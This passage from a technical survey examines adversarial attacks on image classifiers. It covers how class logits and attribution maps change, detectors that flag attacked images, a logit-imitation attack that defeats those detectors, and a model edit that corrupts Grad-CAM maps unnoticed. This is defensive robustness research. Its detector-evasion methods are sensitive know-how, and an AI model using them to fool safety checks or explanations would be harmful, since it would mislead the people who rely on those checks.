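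Parts of the procedure favoured nearby classes, though. The attack saved the smallest perturbation that fooled the receiving network, so each saved example lies just past a decision boundary. Ordinary noise or a contrast change within the same limit of 38/255 per pixel also changed at least one network's answer for 9,615 of the 19,025 photos, so some of the near misses are probably mistakes that the network would make under almost any disturbance.

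The top-five share is compatible with the 2022 study by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in which cross-entropy attacks on ResNet-50 reached classes that had ranked 160th on average before the attack. If 71.1% of the new classes come from ranks 2 to 5 and the rest come evenly from the other 995 classes, the average rank is about 148.

Even in untargeted attacks, the winning class isn't always similar to the original. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) attack with a single image filter, a 5 by 5 grid of weights. They convolve the photo with the filter and add the result to the photo. They train the weights on 1,000 photos to raise the loss of the original class, then use the same filter on every new photo. At a gentle setting, where the typical pixel change is about 3% of the full range, 39.1% of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 ended in "window screen". The next most common class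 had 1.6%. At a stronger setting, with typical changes of about 10%, "swing" came first with 20.1% and "mountain bike" second with 10.4%. None of the five most common classes at one setting were among the five most common at the other.

The difference probably arises because a fixed filter adds the same kind of texture to every photo. A fine mesh would plausibly raise the "window screen" logit whatever else is in the picture. So misclassifications tend to go to nearby classes when the attacker fits the perturbation to the image, but a few unrelated classes can account for most of the successful attacks when the attacker uses one fixed filter for all images.

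For attacks fitted to the image, the meanings of the class names roughly indicate which classes are easy or hard to reach. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compares several measures of similarity between labels. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, identified hard-to-reach classes better than WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet's groups. The two identified easy-to-reach classes about equally well.

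### What the probabilities hide

Papers on attacks often report the confidence of the new class, meaning its softmax probability. As an attack continues, this number soon stops changing, even if the class's logit keeps rising. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its class leads a single rival by about 17 logits, or 999 tied rivals by about 24.

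Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, show how far a logit can rise after that point. They took a photo that ResNet-50 classified as an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99 and made three altered versions that the model classified as a radio with a confidence of 1. Although the confidence was the same for all three, their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine photo in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for the class "radio" was about 23.

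At each step, these targeted attacks moved the pixels along the gradient of the "radio" logit, and the only limit on the perturbation was that pixel values had to stay valid. A logit of 4,000 therefore indicates what ResNet-50 can produce, and an attack that changed each pixel by at most a few brightness levels would normally reach a much lower logit.

A strong attack can also look weak when judged by its confidence. In another experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, always taking the larger step on the lower one. Once both are far above the rest, a gap of 0.4 between them gives probabilities of about 60% and 40%, however high the two logits are. They made these examples on one network, VGG-16, and tested them on another, ResNet-50. As the attack continued, the examples fooled ResNet-50 increasingly often, while their confidence on VGG-16 stayed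 near 0.6. With three classes raised together, the confidence could fall to just above one third.

Logits this extreme are easy to detect. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a threshold for each class from the logits of correctly classified training images:

$$T_c = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Here a quarter of the logits fall below $Q_1$ and three quarters fall below $Q_3$. The detector flags a new image as adversarial if the image's top logit exceeds $T_c$. With $k = 3$, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images across five combinations of dataset and network. For ResNet-50, $k = 3.9$ was enough to avoid flagging any genuine images.

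The coverage reported for this detector is a fraction of the logit range, although Ozbulak and colleagues describe it as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. They give a coverage of 26% for handwritten digits, 68% for CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% for three ImageNet networks. The formula takes the highest logit that any attack reached for a class and computes how much of the range from zero to that maximum lies above the threshold. If the maximum is 250 and the threshold is 50, the coverage is 80%, even if nearly every attacked image has a top logit below 50.

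An attack that stops near the decision boundary, as DeepFool does, would rarely trigger the detector. Ozbulak and colleagues also concede that an attacker who knows about the threshold can cap the logit, and they propose the method only as a first filter that takes little compute. The size of the top logit depends mostly on how long the attack runs, so more general evidence of an attack has to come from the pattern of scores across all classes.

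### How much of the pattern survives

One way to study that pattern is to compare the 1,000 logits of an attacked image with those of the clean image. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed the network VGG19 the image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum, then computed the correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of logits rise and fall in exact proportion across classes, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

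The first test added together the two photos in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photos and compared the logits of the sum with those of each photo. In 445 pairs, the sum received the label of one of the two photos, and in 96% of those cases that photo's logits correlated more strongly with the sum's than the other photo's did. The correlation is therefore a decent guide to which input dominates. Adding random noise of moderate strength to a photo barely changed the pattern of its logits. In one example, the logits of the noisy photo had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean one.

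The results for attacks depend on whether the perturbation was made for one image. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that fools the network on most images. When Zhang and colleagues added one to a photo, the logits for the combined image resembled those for the perturbation alone more than those for the photo alone. When the universal perturbation was targeted, the combined image's logits had almost no correlation with the photo's. They conclude that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the photo acts as noise. This would fit the filter attack that caused so many photos to be classified as window screens, although a filter's output, unlike a universal perturbation, varies with the photo.

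By contrast, when a PGD perturbation made for one image is classified on its own, its logits correlate only weakly with those of the attacked image. The attacked image's logits keep much of the clean photo's pattern. The comparison in the main text uses only one photo, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement. Two sets of logits can also be highly correlated even if the original class falls from first place to 500th out of 1,000, because the other 999 logits dominate the calculation.

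This suggests that an image-specific attack changes a few scores a lot and most scores a little. The small changes could still be regular enough to reveal the attack.

### Recovering the original class from the logits

Li, Xie and colleagues tested whether the logits of an attacked image contain enough information to work out the correct answer. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019), they trained a small network, the corrector, which receives only the 1,000 logits and never the image. It has one hidden layer of 10,000 units and returns 1,000 corrected logits. The training data were logits of clean and attacked ImageNet photos, with the correct label as the desired answer. The main attack was untargeted PGD with ten steps and a limit of 16/255 per pixel. On the full validation set of 50,000 photos, the results were:

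| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean, corrected | Under PGD | Under PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

PGD reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, and the corrector restored it to 72.39%, less than four percentage points below its accuracy on unperturbed photos. The scores therefore still contained information about the right answer after the attack.

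The DenseNet-121 result is stranger, because the corrector was right on 88.29% of the attacked photos, while the network was right on only 74.47% of the clean ones. For at least 13.8% of the photos, or about 6,900, the network was wrong without any attack, but the corrector found the correct label after the attack. On those photos, the corrector can't have recovered an answer that the network had given before. The same corrector reached only 72.20% on clean logits, so skill at fixing ordinary mistakes doesn't explain the result either.

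The extra information almost certainly came from the attack, because PGD uses a label to compute its loss and Li and colleagues gave it the correct one. Suppose a photo shows a tabby cat and the network already classifies it as a tiger cat. The attack still lowers the tabby score relative to the others, because "tabby" is the label in the loss. The tabby score may end up unusually low for a photo that gets high scores for other cats, and a corrector can learn to associate that pattern with the label "tabby".

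Li and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", where networks trained on attacked images do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Earlier work had found label leaking only with single-step attacks, but here it appears with an iterative attack that starts from a random point. If an attacker used the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, the scores would presumably contain information about that prediction, so the corrector could not improve on the clean accuracy this way.

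Removing the corrector's hidden layer lowered its accuracy on attacked photos from 75.4% to 41.9%, measured on 1,000 photos that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. A simple rule such as "choose the class with the lowest logit" is therefore not enough. The relation between the attacked scores and the right label evidently involves combinations of classes.

Li and colleagues also report that PGD usually raised the average of all the logits. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding by Zhang, Benz and colleagues that ResNet-50's logits sum to almost exactly zero with or without an attack. Both can be true if the increase is tiny or if the networks differ in this respect.

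### Supporting classes

To find out which scores the corrector used, Li and colleagues measured how its output responds to each input logit. Let $g_i$ be the corrected logit of the correct class $i$, and let $C$ be the number of classes. For each input logit $z_k$, they computed

$$S_k = \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_k} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{l}\frac{\partial g_l}{\partial z_k}$$

$S_k$ is large if raising $z_k$ raises the corrected score of the right class or lowers the corrected scores in general. Each of 1,000 photos has a list of the ten classes with the largest $S_k$, and the supporting classes are the ten that appear most often in these lists.

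For PGD, mostly the same few supporting classes helped recover the correct class, whatever the photo showed. The most important was "manhole cover", which lowered the average corrected score the most on all three networks. When Li and colleagues lowered the logits of the supporting classes by 20, the correction almost always failed.

Lowering the logits by 20 is a drastic test, though. The change is larger than the average top logit of a clean photo, so the altered scores were unlike anything in the training data. The supporting classes are also evidence about how the corrector works, and only indirectly about the attack. Plausibly, PGD shifts the scores of a few unrelated classes in a regular way, and the corrector uses those shifts to estimate how the other scores have moved.

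If the corrector had found something common to all adversarial examples, a corrector trained on one attack should work on another. Li and colleagues tried this with four attacks on ResNet-50. MIM is a version of PGD without the random start, in which each step also includes a running total of earlier gradients. The table gives the accuracy after correction, on the same 1,000 photos as before:

| Corrector trained on | Photos attacked with PGD | Photos attacked with MIM | Photos attacked with DeepFool | Photos attacked with Carlini-Wagner |
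|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

PGD and MIM are nearly the same attack, and a corrector trained on one works almost as well against the other. The corrector trained on DeepFool doesn't work against either.

Where each attack stops probably explains most of this. DeepFool stops while the original class is still a close second, so a corrector can often recover it by promoting the runner-up. The most important class for correcting a DeepFool example was always the correct class. After PGD, the original class is often hundreds of places down the ranking, and promoting the runner-up doesn't help. The Carlini-Wagner attack also stopped close to the boundary in these tests. A clean photo with two close scores looks much like an attacked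 one, and the Carlini-Wagner corrector made the most mistakes on clean photos, where accuracy fell from 100% to 82.8%.

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer of correctors between attacks to the overlap between the attacks' supporting classes. On a scale where 1 means identical sets with identical frequencies, the overlap is 0.97 for PGD and MIM, 0.92 for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, 0.90 for PGD and DeepFool, and 0.86 for PGD and Carlini-Wagner. This order roughly matches how well the correctors transfer. But overlap can be at most part of the explanation, because it is the same in both directions, while the PGD corrector recovered 54.5% of the DeepFool examples and the DeepFool corrector recovered none of the PGD examples.

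### Detecting an attack by adding noise

A different kind of trace appears only when someone disturbs the attacked image. Roth and colleagues add random noise to an image and watch how the gaps between logits change. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the network predicts for the image $x$, attacked or not. For every other class $k$ and noise $\eta$, they compute

$$g_k(x,\eta) = \big[z_k(x+\eta) - z_{\hat y}(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_k(x) - z_{\hat y}(x)\big]$$

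A positive value means that the noise brought class $k$ closer to the predicted class. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues subtract the average change for that pair on clean images and divide by its standard deviation. They then average over many samples of noise. If the result for any class exceeds its threshold, the test flags the image, and the class that exceeds its threshold by the most becomes the corrected answer.

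In the earlier example, the attack ended with logits of 2 for dog, 6 for cat and 1.5 for horse. If noise changes them to 3, 5.2 and 1.6 on average, dog gains 1.8 on cat and horse gains 0.9. Suppose that for genuine cat photos, dog's gain averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and horse's averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Dog's gain is then five standard deviations above its average, while horse's is only one above. The test would flag the image and identify dog as the original class, although cat still has the highest score.

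Adding random noise to an attacked image rarely restores the original answer by itself. Roth and colleagues found that as they added noise, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class except the one the attack produced, but on average it never became the highest. They describe the attacked image as sitting in a narrow cone surrounded by the region of the original class. A random step away from the attacked image therefore tends to favour the original class over the remaining classes.

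On three CIFAR-10 networks, the test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of images attacked with PGD and flagged at most 1.4% of clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% of attacked images and flagged 0.3% to 1.9% of clean ones. With a second classifier trained on the noise statistics, the best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 92.7% of attacked images, compared with 2.6% without the defence.

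Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so being closer to a boundary does not explain why noise affects them more. The test also worked on attacks not used to train the second classifier. It caught 96.1% of the examples from a version of PGD that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. It also caught 91.6% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images.

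None of these attackers knew about the test. Roth and colleagues also tried an attacker who does, and who averages each PGD step over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the perturbation also works under noise. Detection fell to between 71.4% and 81.3% on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and accuracy on attacked images to about 56%. They considered this remarkably high against an attacker who fully knows the defence.

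### Attacks that imitate normal scores

It turned out that the attacker could do much better. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, point out that an attack that performs well under noise still has no reason to make the other classes' scores look normal. Their attack includes that requirement. For each class, they average the logits over all clean images that the network assigns to it, and do the same for noisy copies of those images. This gives two profiles, $h_{y'}$ and $h'_{y'}$, which describe how the whole set of scores normally looks for a genuine member of class $y'$. The attacker then looks for a small perturbation that minimises

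$$\alpha\,\|z(x) - h_{y'}\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|z(x+\eta) - h'_{y'}\|_2$$

where $x$ is now the attacked image and $\alpha = 0.25$. The attack is targeted, because the attacker has to choose which class to imitate. An untargeted attacker could use it too, by choosing any convenient class.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the noise test and a stronger detector of their own, a small neural network that receives the logits of the image and the average logits of its noisy copies. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The table gives the share of attacked images that each detector caught at one typical noise level, with the threshold set so that 5% of clean images cause a false alarm:

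| Attack | Noise test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitation of normal logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The imitation attack almost completely defeats both detectors. Their detection rates are lower than the false alarm rate, so by this measure the attacked images looked more normal than real ones. This makes sense, since the attacker aims for the average profile and real images scatter around it.

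Training the detector on imitation attacks helped only until attackers targeted the new detector. A detector that had seen such examples caught 62.7% of them, but an attacker who included that detector in the loss reduced the rate to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated many times between attacking the detector and retraining it. The final detector caught 2.9% of the examples from a new attack of the same kind.

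They conclude that no detector can rely on the statistics of logits. That is a strong claim to base on experiments with one network and ten classes. An attacker on ImageNet would have to match 1,000 logits with the same small perturbation, which may be harder. In an ordinary attack, the positions of the remaining classes are a by-product, because the loss gives the attacker no reason to control them. But the experiments show that an attacker can control them, at least on CIFAR-10. The supporting classes, the drift back toward the original class under noise and the extreme top logits measured earlier are therefore traces of particular attacks, and an adversarial example can exist without them.

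### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most measurements of the full set of scores come from convolutional networks, and several date from 2018 to 2020. For vision transformers, the best evidence on class scores is the count of new classes at the start of this section. That count included two transformers among its seven networks, and Ozbulak and colleagues report the same tendency toward top-five and related classes on all seven. More recent work on transformers tends to examine the network's internals instead. *PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks from the attention pattern, which records how strongly each patch of the image influences the others. For six attacks on three transformers, its detector gave a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one more than 95% of the time.

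CLIP computes its class scores differently from the other networks here. It has no fixed list of classes. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns the image and each text into vectors, called embeddings. If both have length 1, with $e$ for the image and $t_k$ for the text of class $k$, the score is

$$s_k = t_k \cdot e$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it always lies between −1 and 1. It can't grow to extreme values as the top logit of ResNet-50 did, so a detector that looks for such values would have little to find.

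The formula also allows a prediction about the other classes. If an attack changes the image embedding by $\Delta e$, the score of class $k$ changes by $t_k\cdot\Delta e$, and for two classes $i$ and $k$

$$|\Delta s_i - \Delta s_k| \le \|t_i - t_k\|_2\,\|\Delta e\|_2$$

The scores of classes with similar text embeddings must therefore change by similar amounts. If CLIP gives "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" nearly the same embedding, an attack that raises the "tabby cat" score a lot will also raise the "tiger cat" score. This is the last-layer argument from the previous section, with text embeddings in place of the weight vectors. It holds for any list of classes, including classes the user adds after the attack.

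Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise to clean and attacked images and measured how far CLIP's image embeddings moved, relative to their length. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images. With stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images moved disproportionately more. Xing and colleagues call the first effect "false stability" and found it on average across 16 datasets, with 100 images from each.

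This result can be consistent with the noise test, which relies on attacked images being less robust, because the two experiments measure different things. Roth and colleagues look at the direction of the change, in particular whether it favours one class over the predicted one, while Xing and colleagues measure only its total length. An embedding could move very little and still move toward the original class. Xing and colleagues also used a different type of model, CLIP, which may partly explain the contrast.

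Xing and colleagues built a defence on this finding, and its results suggest that the original class is still nearby after an attack. If an image looks falsely stable, the defence adds a second small perturbation, chosen to move the embedding as far as possible from where the attack left it. This step uses no labels and favours no class, yet average accuracy on attacked images rose from 2.7% to 39.2% across the 16 datasets, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Moving away from the attacked embedding often leads back to the correct answer, which resembles the cone that Roth and colleagues described for CIFAR-10.

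The attacker in that experiment knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. With a larger attack limit of 4/255, accuracy was 20.6% with the defence and 0.1% without it. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defence may be able to get around it, as happened with similar defences for conventional networks. False stability could then be another feature specific to a particular attack.

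## How a change in class scores reaches the attribution map

If the attribution method is complete, an attack that lowers the "dog" score must also change the "dog" map, because the map's pixel values can't all stay the same when their total changes. The change in each class's score therefore sets a minimum size for the change in its map, for any network and any attack.

### Maps that add up to the score

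Let $R_i^c(x)$ be the value that the map for class $c$ gives pixel $i$. For a complete method,

$$\sum_i R_i^c(x) = z_c(x) - r_c$$

where $r_c$ doesn't depend on the image. In Integrated Gradients it is the logit of the baseline. In CAM, with the map's values divided by the number of grid positions, it is the constant term of the last layer. If the baseline is the same for the clean and the attacked image, $r_c$ cancels when we subtract one map from the other. With $\Delta$ for the attacked value minus the clean value,

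$$\sum_i \Delta R_i^c = \Delta z_c \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_i |\Delta R_i^c| \;\ge\; |\Delta z_c|$$

The inequality holds because increases and decreases can cancel in the first sum but not in the second.

In the dog, cat and horse example, the attack moved the logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 2, 6 and 1.5. The total absolute change is therefore at least 3 in the dog map, 3 in the cat map and 0.5 in the horse map.

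The total absolute change in an attribution map can be much larger than the change in the sum of its values. Suppose the dog map has four pixels with values 3, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 5, and after the attack the values must sum to 2. If they become 1, 1, 0 and 0, the total absolute change is 3, the same as the change in the sum. If they become 0, 0, 0 and 2, the total absolute change is 7.

Besides CAM and Integrated Gradients, the argument covers two other methods that Sarpong and Commey list. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network and keeps the total the same at every layer, and DeepLIFT divides up the score's difference from a baseline. The argument also applies to the fox photos that Ozbulak and colleagues altered. The totals of complete maps for the "radio" logit must differ by about 400 between the versions with logits of about 100 and 500, although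 the model's confidence is the same for both.

### A lower bound for two classes

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, derive a bound that depends only on the clean image's scores. Their Proposition 1 averages the map change over the original class $y$ and the new class $y'$:

$$\frac12\sum_i |\Delta R_i^{y}| + \frac12\sum_i |\Delta R_i^{y'}| \;\ge\; \frac12\big(z_y(x) - z_{y'}(x)\big)$$

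The proof takes a few lines. Completeness gives one inequality for each class:

$$\sum_i |\Delta R_i^{y}| \ge z_y(x) - z_y(x+\delta), \qquad \sum_i |\Delta R_i^{y'}| \ge z_{y'}(x+\delta) - z_{y'}(x)$$

Adding them and regrouping the right-hand side gives

$$\sum_i |\Delta R_i^{y}| + \sum_i |\Delta R_i^{y'}| \;\ge\; \big[z_y(x) - z_{y'}(x)\big] + \big[z_{y'}(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

The second bracket is the new class's lead on the attacked image. It can't be negative, because the model now predicts $y'$. Dropping it and dividing by two gives the proposition.

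In the example, the clean gap between dog and cat is 2, so the bound is 1. After the attack, the cat logit leads by 4, and including that lead in the inequality raises the minimum to $(2+4)/2 = 3$, the average of the changes in the two logits. The proposition's bound is therefore close to the best possible for an attack that stops just past the boundary, like DeepFool, but weak for PGD.

The proof does not require the attacker to choose $y'$ in advance. The bound is smallest when the runner-up wins and larger when a lower-ranked class wins. If the attack in the example had changed the prediction to "horse", the clean gap would have been 4 and the bound 2.

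Boopathy and colleagues compared the change in class activation maps with its lower bound on small networks. For handwritten digits, the median change was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11. For CIFAR-10, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. The change and the bound can be this close only if the new class ends with a small lead and most grid cells change in the same direction.

The bound has to include both classes because either map alone might not have to change. Suppose the dog logit stays at 5 while the cat logit rises from 3 to 7. The attack succeeds, but completeness doesn't require the dog map to change. This is realistic, since Ma and colleagues found defended networks on which an attack could succeed even as the original class's logit rose. If we average over all classes instead, the same proof gives a bound of only the clean gap divided by the number of classes, which is 0.002 for a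 gap of 2 and 1,000 classes.

### What the bound leaves open

The proposition does not constrain where in the image the change occurs. The 3-unit drop in the dog map could be on the dog's head, on the grass behind it, or spread across the whole image.

The change may also not be visible in the map. A total change of 3 spread evenly over a 7 by 7 grid is about 0.06 per cell, and over the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour image it is about 0.00001 per value. Software also usually rescales each heat map to its own maximum, which can hide the change completely. If the attack multiplied every value in the dog map by 0.4, the total would fall from 5 to 2, as completeness requires, but the rescaled picture would be identical. The rank correlation between the two maps, a common measure of their similarity, would also be perfect.

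Attribution methods without completeness do not guarantee that a change in a class score will change the map. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a logit is the same for every image, so an attack can change the predicted class without changing any logit's gradient map. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which can also hide a change. If the values before that step go from 3, 2 and 0 to 3, 2 and −3, the score falls from 5 to 2, but the displayed map remains 3, 2 and 0.

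Completeness also sets no upper limit on how much an attribution map can change while the score stays the same. For example, a map can go from 3, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 1, 1 and 3 while the score stays at 5. How much the map can change depends on how sharply the network's gradients change from one input to the next.

### Logit maps and probability maps

So far the maps have explained logits. Many studies explain the softmax probability instead, and an attack affects the two kinds of map differently. The derivative of the probability of class $c$ with respect to a logit is $p_c(1-p_c)$ for its own logit and $-p_c\,p_j$ for the logit of any other class $j$. The chain rule then gives

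$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla_x z_c - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x z_j\Big)$$

where the sum includes $c$ itself. The gradient map of a probability is the class's own logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, scaled by $p_c$.

Since $J = -\log p_y$, the gradient of the original class's probability is a negative multiple of the loss gradient that the attacker uses, $\nabla_x p_y = -p_y\nabla_x J$. FGSM therefore moves every pixel against the sign of its value in the clean image's gradient map for that probability. The gradient map of the logit has no such exact relation to the attack, because it leaves out the other classes.

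Moving the $c$ term out of the sum makes the competition between classes explicit:

$$\nabla_x p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla_x z_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\nabla_x z_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}}$$

Wang and Wang call the expression in brackets the weighted contrast (*Why Not Other Classes?*, 2022). For the original class, each weight $\alpha_s$ is the share of the total upward weight that a cross-entropy attack puts on another class $s$.

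The formula has a consequence that is easy to overlook: an attack can change a probability map without changing any logit gradient. Take a linear classifier with three pixels in which each logit simply equals one pixel. The clean input is (5, 3, 1) and the attacked input is (2, 6, 1.5), which gives the logits of the running example. The maps for "cat" are:

| Input | Gradient of the cat logit | Gradient of the cat probability |
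|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.102, 0.104, −0.002) |
| Attacked | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.017, 0.028, −0.010) |

The logit map doesn't change. The probability map shrinks to about a quarter of its size at the cat pixel, and its shape changes too. The horse pixel's magnitude rises from 2% of the cat pixel's before the attack to 38% afterwards, because dog is no longer cat's only serious competitor. Rescaling the map for display would hide the shrinkage but not the change of shape.

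The shrinkage comes from the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$. For "dog", this factor is 0.12 at the start, 0.25 when dog and cat are equally probable, and 0.02 at the end. An attack that makes the model nearly certain of the new class therefore shrinks the gradient maps of all class probabilities towards zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives this as one reason for using logits instead of probabilities when tracing a language model's predictions to the model's components. The paper studies next-word predictions, but the formula is the same.

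*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) suggests the log-probability as a third option. Its gradient is the expression for $\nabla_x p_c$ without the leading $p_c$. After the attack in the example, the log-probability map for "dog" is back to nearly full size, while the one for "cat" still has a factor of $1-p_c$, or 0.03. In the paper's preliminary tests with Grad-CAM, the log-probability maps looked almost the same as the probability maps, as expected from the formula, since the two differ only by a constant factor before they are rescaled for display.

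The completeness argument works for probabilities too, with $p$ in place of $z$. In the example, the forced changes are:

| Class | Logit | Minimum change in a logit map | Probability | Minimum change in a probability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 → 2 | 3 | 0.867 → 0.018 | 0.849 |
| Cat | 3 → 6 | 3 | 0.117 → 0.971 | 0.854 |
| Horse | 1 → 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 → 0.011 | 0.005 |

After the attack, the total of the logit map for the horse class rises, while the total of the probability map falls. Two studies of the same image could therefore disagree about whether the attack increased the evidence for "horse" and both be right, if one used the logit map and the other the probability map.

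Authors don't always make clear which score they explain. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used library, usually leave out the softmax step. Popular tools therefore apply Integrated Gradients to logits, although its inventors proposed it for probabilities.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

Wang and Wang tested this on nine convolutional networks by changing the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos in favour of a class, moving the pixels in the direction of each kind of gradient map. Moving along the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most. The change in the logit did not match the change in probability or accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test and got the same pattern. They used a perturbation limit three times the published one, after learning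 that Wang and Wang had actually used that limit. The result is close to what the definitions imply, because moving along the gradient of a quantity raises that quantity. But it confirms that logits and probabilities can change differently on real networks, even for small perturbations.

In one example, the network gave a photo of a black-footed albatross a probability of 73% for "northern fulmar", another seabird, and 22% for "albatross". The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both classes highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang blurred the regions with negative values in the albatross map, which should have raised the albatross probability. It fell below 5%, because most of the bird counted in favour of both classes, but more strongly in favour of the fulmar. When they instead blurred the negative regions in the Grad-CAM map of the probability, the albatross probability rose to 84%.

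The pattern held across a collection of bird photos. For photos where the second-ranked class had a probability above 10%, Wang and Wang kept only the regions with positive values in that class's map and blurred the rest. The second-ranked class's share of the two leading classes' combined probability rose from 29% to 41% with the logit map and to 78% with the probability map. Eriksson and colleagues got 46% and 76%, respectively. These tests favour probability maps, though, because they measure success by comparing two classes. Wang and Wang concede that logit maps are better at locating the object.

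Recommendations conflict on whether to explain probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but suggest logits for Grad-CAM, where vanishing gradients are a problem. For methods that collect gradients along a path, they advise probabilities, since some part of the path usually has a usable gradient. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite, with CAM methods doing better on probabilities and path methods on logits. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching its own path method from probabilities to logits worsened the faithfulness score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. There may be no general answer, and a comparison of clean and attacked maps is hard to interpret without knowing which score the maps explain.

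### A change that all logits share

Another weakness of logit maps is that they can change when the probabilities don't, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the softmax output. Adding $t(x)$ to each logit $z_c(x)$, where $t$ is any function of the image, leaves the probabilities the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla_x z_c + \nabla_x t$, and $\nabla_x t$ can be anything. The new term cancels in the formula for $\nabla_x p_c$, because it appears both in $\nabla_x z_c$ and in the average subtracted from it, whose weights sum to 1.

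Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last feature grid, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. No prediction changed, but the Grad-CAM map of the logit now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog. The maps of the probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't repair the logit maps, because the training loss depends on the probabilities, which $t$ does not affect.

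Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this manipulation changes the model and leaves the image alone. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could do it and that it would be hard to notice. But their version might be easy to find for someone who looks at the logits, because adding a large number to all 1,000 of them would move their sum far from the near-zero value that Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured.

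The shared term also matters for ordinary attacks on an unmodified network. If $t(x)$ falls by 3 between the clean and the attacked image, the dog logit falls by 6 instead of 3, the cat logit doesn't move, and the horse logit falls by 2.5. Completeness then requires the dog map's total to change by 6 and the cat map's total to stay the same. If $t(x)$ rises by 3 instead, the cat map's total has to change by 6 and the dog map's stays the same. The probabilities are the same whether $t(x)$ falls, rises or doesn't change, so a term that has no effect on the decision partly determines which class's map has to change and by how much.

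Proposition 1 does not depend on $t$, because $t$ cancels from both the clean gap and the final lead, which are differences of logits. This is another reason to use two classes. In every version of the example, the average forced change for dog and cat is at least 3.

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already concluded from the same freedom that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. They also show that the gradient of the loss is safer than logit gradients but still not safe to rely on. For example, adding a sine wave of height 0.001 to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but the wave's slope can be arbitrarily large if its frequency is high enough.

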